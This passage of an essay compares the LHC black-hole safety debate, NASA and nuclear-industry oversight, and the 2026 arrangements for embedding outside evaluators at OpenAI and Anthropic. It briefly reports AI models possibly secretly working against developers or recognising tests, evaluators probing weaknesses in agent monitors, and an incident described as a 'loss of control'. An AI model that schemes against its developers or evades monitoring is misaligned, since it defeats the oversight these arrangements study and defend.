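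A neutral black hole's growth rate would depend on the extra dimensions. Below some *crossover distance*, gravity would be much stronger than usual, so a larger crossover distance would let the black hole pull in matter from further away. Giddings and Mangano found that if the crossover distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the solar system has left. With a larger crossover distance, it could take tens of thousands of years or less.

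To exclude those cases, they looked at white dwarfs, which are dense enough to stop a fast neutral black hole. A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star and can hold as much matter as the Sun in a body about the size of the Earth. In the most dangerous cases, cosmic rays would have made black holes inside white dwarfs, and these would have destroyed the stars within thousands of years. Astronomers have found white dwarfs more than a billion years old, which rules out any crossover distance above about 1.5 nanometres. The argument about slow growth covers every distance below 20 nanometres, so the two ranges overlap and no dangerous case remains.

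A white dwarf's magnetic field can reduce the energy of incoming cosmic rays, so only some white dwarfs are useful as evidence. By Johnson's count, Giddings and Mangano relied on eight with a suitable mass, magnetic field and age. They also cited neutron stars, which are even denser, but did not treat that evidence as certain, partly because it depended on cosmic particles that nobody had yet measured.

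Plaga called Giddings and Mangano's paper "excellent" but published two objections to it seven weeks after it appeared. The first relied on a different model of black holes, in which they might grow much faster. Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days that he had applied a formula inconsistently. The two physicists who had devised the model later co-wrote a paper arguing that such black holes posed no danger at the LHC. Plaga's second objection was that Giddings and Mangano had assumed a minimum size for the black holes, and that smaller ones might pass through a white dwarf. According to Johnson, they had not answered this objection by 2009.

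Johnson thought physicists had quietly dropped one safety argument after another while keeping the same conclusion. That is a fair reason for suspicion, since people who have already decided on an answer do the same. But he goes too far in suggesting that CERN had given up on the evaporation argument. Ellis and colleagues still relied on it in 2008, and used the astronomical evidence as a safeguard in case it failed. Readers could also check the new calculations without trusting anyone's motives.

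He has a better case about the wording, because the claims grew stronger while the evidence stayed the same. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues turned this into "no conceivable danger". The CERN committee that reviewed both papers then called the result "proof" and said it excluded any possibility of danger.

### A safety argument that might be wrong

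Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made a criticism that doesn't depend on finding a mistake in the physics. A calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the chance of a disaster that the experts correctly judged very unlikely, and the second is the chance of a disaster that happens because they missed something.

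Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Such reports have a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and if this one does, the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. Making the first term smaller would change almost nothing. In a talk at Oxford, Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at less than 10⁻⁴⁰, as *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts. That could be correct if the theory is, but nobody can be that sure of a theory.

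A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Physics may be more reliable, but the RHIC safety case had a flaw. It relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years.

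Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody could claim it was that low without a further argument.

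Physicists can reply that the further argument exists. Even if a safety paper is flawed, a disaster would still require extra dimensions in the right range and black holes that are stable and lose their charge. If each of these three conditions had a one-in-a-hundred chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a million, far below 0.15%. Using that figure in the earlier example would bring the total risk down to about two in a billion. But physicists would base those chances on the same theories that might be wrong.

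Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw in the RHIC argument and still put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year, which gives physicists some support. The white dwarf argument doesn't share that flaw, because people on Earth would still be here to notice if distant white dwarfs were missing.

Physicists might also object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that nobody has suggested how that could happen, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel out. Critics of the collider, however, had described a way it could destroy the Earth.

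Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for using several arguments, each of which covers the case where the one before it fails. If three independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion. Giddings and Mangano's three arguments are not fully independent, since evaporation and loss of charge involve closely related physics. The white dwarf argument adds the most protection because it doesn't depend on knowing what happens inside a black hole.

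### What the years since then show

The LHC has run since 2010, at up to 6.8 TeV per proton, without destroying the Earth, which is strong evidence against any disaster that would have been quick. Plaga had suggested that a black hole might release energy equal to 12 million tons of TNT every second, and no such release has been observed. Rössler's five years were to start when the collider reached full energy. It is still about 3% short, but it would be odd if that made the difference.

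The LHC's safe running is almost no evidence against the slow disasters. In some of the cases that Giddings and Mangano considered, a black hole would take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth, so 16 years would pass quietly whether or not one had formed. Ellis was therefore wrong to tell colleagues in August 2008 that within a few weeks "we will know that LSAG was right" (LSAG was CERN's safety group). The evidence from white dwarfs is the reason to dismiss the slow cases, and it was just as strong before the LHC started.

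The years without a disaster also don't show that the safety checks were wasted. A warning can be worth investigating even if it is probably false, as in the earlier example of critics' alarms.

### What AI developers can offer instead

Physicists could answer their critics because they had well-tested theories. Even when they assumed Hawking was wrong, they could calculate how gravity pulls on matter at larger distances. AI developers have no comparable theory that predicts what a more capable model will do. A developer might claim a one-in-a-million risk, but its safety argument could easily have a one-in-ten chance of being flawed. If a flaw meant a 1% chance of disaster, the real risk would be about one in a thousand.

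But few people who work on AI claim a risk as low as one in a million. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection that a terrible enough story could stop any project, however improbable the story. It replies that this does not apply to AI, because the claimed chances of disaster are "very far from tiny" and come from expert judgement. When insiders put the risk at 10%, the chance of a hidden flaw hardly matters. The dispute is about the first term in the formula, which physicists had made negligible.

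Physicists could point to cosmic rays, which had already produced similar collisions billions of times without destroying the stars and planets astronomers observe. AI developers also lack this kind of natural evidence about machines more capable than people. They can test weaker models first, which is useful, but a collider's critics would not have accepted a weaker collider as proof, and the most worrying behaviour may appear only in a model clever enough to recognise a test.

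Publishing the reasoning is the part of CERN's response that AI developers could most easily copy. CERN published late, releasing the two 2008 papers less than three months before it first switched on the machine. But the papers contained the equations, assumptions and astronomical data, so Plaga could look for gaps without working at CERN or asking its permission. To check an AI company's safety argument this way, an outsider usually needs test results that only the company has.

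## Arrangements that make insiders answer outside critics

CERN published its safety argument voluntarily, and OpenAI was free to overrule its council on well-being. Critics can word their objections more gently, but experiments on wording gave mixed results, and critics still won't get access to a company's test data that way. Governments and industries have tried stronger arrangements. They have given engineers authority that programme managers lack, sent in reviewers from rival organisations, placed outside evaluators inside companies, and passed laws.

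### An engineering authority outside the shuttle programme

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but the mission's managers cancelled the request. Foam had hit shuttles before without causing a disaster, and the managers thought of the damage as something to repair after landing. On 1 February Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

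The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA resisted criticism from outsiders as well as from its own engineers. The agency still thought of itself as the organisation that had put people on the Moon, and criticism tended to make it defend its views rather than reconsider them. Its safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money. The Board recommended a separate technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. This authority would set the technical requirements and decide whether the programme could waive any of them.

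Such an authority takes some decisions away from people who will look bad if a launch is late, though it doesn't improve managers' opinion of critics. Boeing had no such separation when Mark Forkner advised airlines against simulator training. He expected to be blamed if regulators required it.

One of the Board's models was SUBSAFE, which the US Navy started after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Under SUBSAFE, the managers building a submarine cannot waive a safety requirement unless separate technical and safety staff agree. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Submarines also improved in other ways, so SUBSAFE can't explain the whole fall in losses, but the fall is too large to be luck.

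NASA opened an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003, whose staff could investigate problems in any programme, and then put its chief engineer in charge of an independent technical authority. A later administrator, Michael Griffin, moved much of that authority to the engineering departments at NASA's field centres. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might come off the fuel tank again. Griffin overruled them, arguing that the crew could wait for rescue on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that a delay would crowd later flights together. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight is weak evidence that he was right.

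In 2003 the engineers' concerns got no further than the mission's managers, but in 2006 they reached Griffin, the head of the agency, who had to answer them publicly. Griffin was responsible for both the schedule and safety, though, so NASA had separated the two only below his level. Such an authority also does little directly for an outside critic, because its engineers work for NASA.

### Reviewers from other nuclear plants

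In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because another accident at any one of them might close all their plants. About every two years, the institute sends each plant a team that includes engineers and operators on loan from other companies. The team watches people work and grades the plant. Chief executives learn each other's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

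A plant manager can hardly dismiss a reviewer who runs the same kind of reactor as an outsider who doesn't understand the work, and may regard the reviewer as a colleague. Working in the same industry doesn't guarantee that, since participants in the Sun Group experiment were cool towards a critic from another company in the same business. But unlike the nuclear companies after Three Mile Island, those participants had no shared danger to worry about.

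American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from several a year at each reactor to fewer than one. The institute probably helped, but the government's regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, and owners made more money when their reactors kept running. Every American nuclear company joined the institute, so there are no American nonmembers to compare its members with.

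Peer pressure also seems to need a regulator's backing. In 1987 the regulator closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Joseph Rees found in his book on the institute that it had pressed the plant's owner for years to improve, without much success. After the closure, the institute's president sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives left.

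The main objection is that the institute keeps its reviews confidential. It has a good reason, since operators may admit more if their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But a plant's neighbours cannot learn whether it got a bad grade, and outsiders cannot check whether the reviewers were too lenient. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could refuse a campaign group's request for safety reports that the institute had shared with it voluntarily.

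Colleagues may also overlook the same things as the people they review. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The institute's reviewers and the government's inspectors had both missed it. Reactor operators would also have been little help to Katsuhiko Ishibashi in Japan, because they know no more about tsunamis than the colleagues they review.

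### Evaluators inside AI companies

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside tester with continuing access to a company's models and practices. This access addresses the information asymmetry, because the company cannot easily dismiss such a tester as uninformed. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments protect against blind spots. But the terms were often restrictive. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let it read the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

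In September, Dario Amodei pledged to admit evaluators and let them publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Neither company gave the BBC a starting date. More than 100 people in the field signed a letter asking that evaluators be meaningfully independent of the companies, according to the BBC's report, which Mesazhi relayed. By October the letter had more than 200 signatures, including Geoffrey Hinton's. The signatories wanted evaluators to have broad access, control of their own findings and protection from retaliation.

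Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The letter's signatories argue that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Faculty could still do honest work, but Accenture might lose a good customer if the report were harsh.

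The companies and evaluators then argued over what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over this because they feared trade secrets would reach competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

Later that month Anthropic gave six METR researchers access on better terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can ask them to remove material in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a removal was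 justified. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi reproduces many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce has six weeks to review the safety tests OpenAI runs after a model's main training, and cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. METR can choose what to look for, but only in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is less than it had proposed. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

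OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Before publishing something it learned by talking to staff, Apollo must establish it independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may also withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because of technical difficulties, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), in Spanish.

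Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that evaluators could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff. She said these conversations matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for such work, that evaluators could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. thezvi approved of the four choices but noted that none of the groups would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

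Access to staff is also less useful if the staff are afraid. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues worried about searches of their personal phones, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to embedding evaluators.

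### What access has produced so far

Outsiders with closer access have already found problems that the companies had missed. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which visitors spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities at each company.

Persistence helped in the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, according to Reuters. An evaluator who accepted the first batch might have published a confident report based on partial evidence.

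METR's largest inside study ran at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, under an arrangement separate from the embedded scheme. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, again with much uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees had estimated in informal Slack polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence and gave reasons that insiders could dispute: people had answered with little thought, and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster.

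Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish accepted that this made the report harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. The second reason is about safety and deserves some weight, but the first mainly protects Anthropic, and readers cannot tell which reason lay behind a particular cut.

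Size is another weakness. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate (*Global Security Mag's Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). How much this matters depends on how often a fault leaves a trace. Suppose the evaluators have time to read 5% of a company's incident records, which they pick at random. If a fault appears in n records, the chance that they see it at least once is

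1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of finding a fault is about 98% if it appears in 80 records, but only about 10% if it appears in two. Six people can therefore find common problems but will probably miss rare ones, and the most dangerous behaviour may be rare. These figures don't hold if the company picks the records.

Money creates a further problem. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. In August, METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report that thezvi cites, though Goodfire declined.

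Even an independent evaluator with full access has only weak methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about anything beyond the test setting (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). So an evaluator may know everything the company knows and still not be able to tell whether a model is safe.

### Laws that require an answer

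All these AI schemes are voluntary. The September White House accord includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. The European Union's code of practice goes a little further by asking developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune (2026).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some insiders who share outside critics' worries. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies had written that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling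 the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

The largest developers must also let these employees make anonymous reports within the company, and must send them monthly updates on what the company is doing about the report. The company can still decide that the employee is wrong, but it has to answer the report.

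SB 53's protection does not cover contractors, or engineers whose work has nothing to do with safety, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct to the authorities. SB 53 also doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell, so it probably would not have helped Balesni and Korbak, if their account of their dismissal is right.

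Governments can also demand answers in court, and a company cannot ignore a lawsuit the way it can ignore a critic's letter. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state still has to prove that accusation.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. A company can't put these off when relations become difficult, as it can an invitation to METR. Technology companies usually object to state AI laws because each state may demand something different, which would take up their time without making anyone safer. They could avoid much of that extra work if states accepted the same audit. Their concern about trade secrets is harder to address, because an auditor may need the very details that competitors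 most want. Financial auditors handle secrets too, but they don't usually publish the evidence behind their opinions. If AI auditors worked the same way, the public would again have to trust them.

Illinois will also need qualified auditors. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Its author supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill to have outside experts judge whether companies' safety plans keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, and expects it to create a market for such experts. Until that market exists, auditors may have to hire from the companies they audit. They also need a standard to audit against, and if that standard is the company's own safety plan, a company with a weak plan could pass every year.

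### Getting close without changing sides

An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after hearing from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected how they drafted the report, according to Reuters. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

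Evaluators with access to a company can still criticize it. In a May review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research, METR (2026) wrote that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, for instance, to Anthropic's reliance on a small staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR access for the longer study that summer.

People who stay outside AI companies avoid the pressure insiders face but may miss the facts. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Company staff had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work, and thezvi asks why so few outsiders believed them. Outsiders had some reason for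 doubt, since the staff's claims also helped advertise the product and outsiders could not see the evidence.

Evaluators could rotate between companies, as bank examiners do, so that none depends too long on one company's goodwill. The companies have instead discussed barring evaluators from working at two labs at once, to protect their secrets. Rotation would also sacrifice knowledge of a company that takes evaluators time to build. METR spent 11 weeks on its study of Anthropic, and its understanding of what might slow the company's progress changed several times over those weeks.
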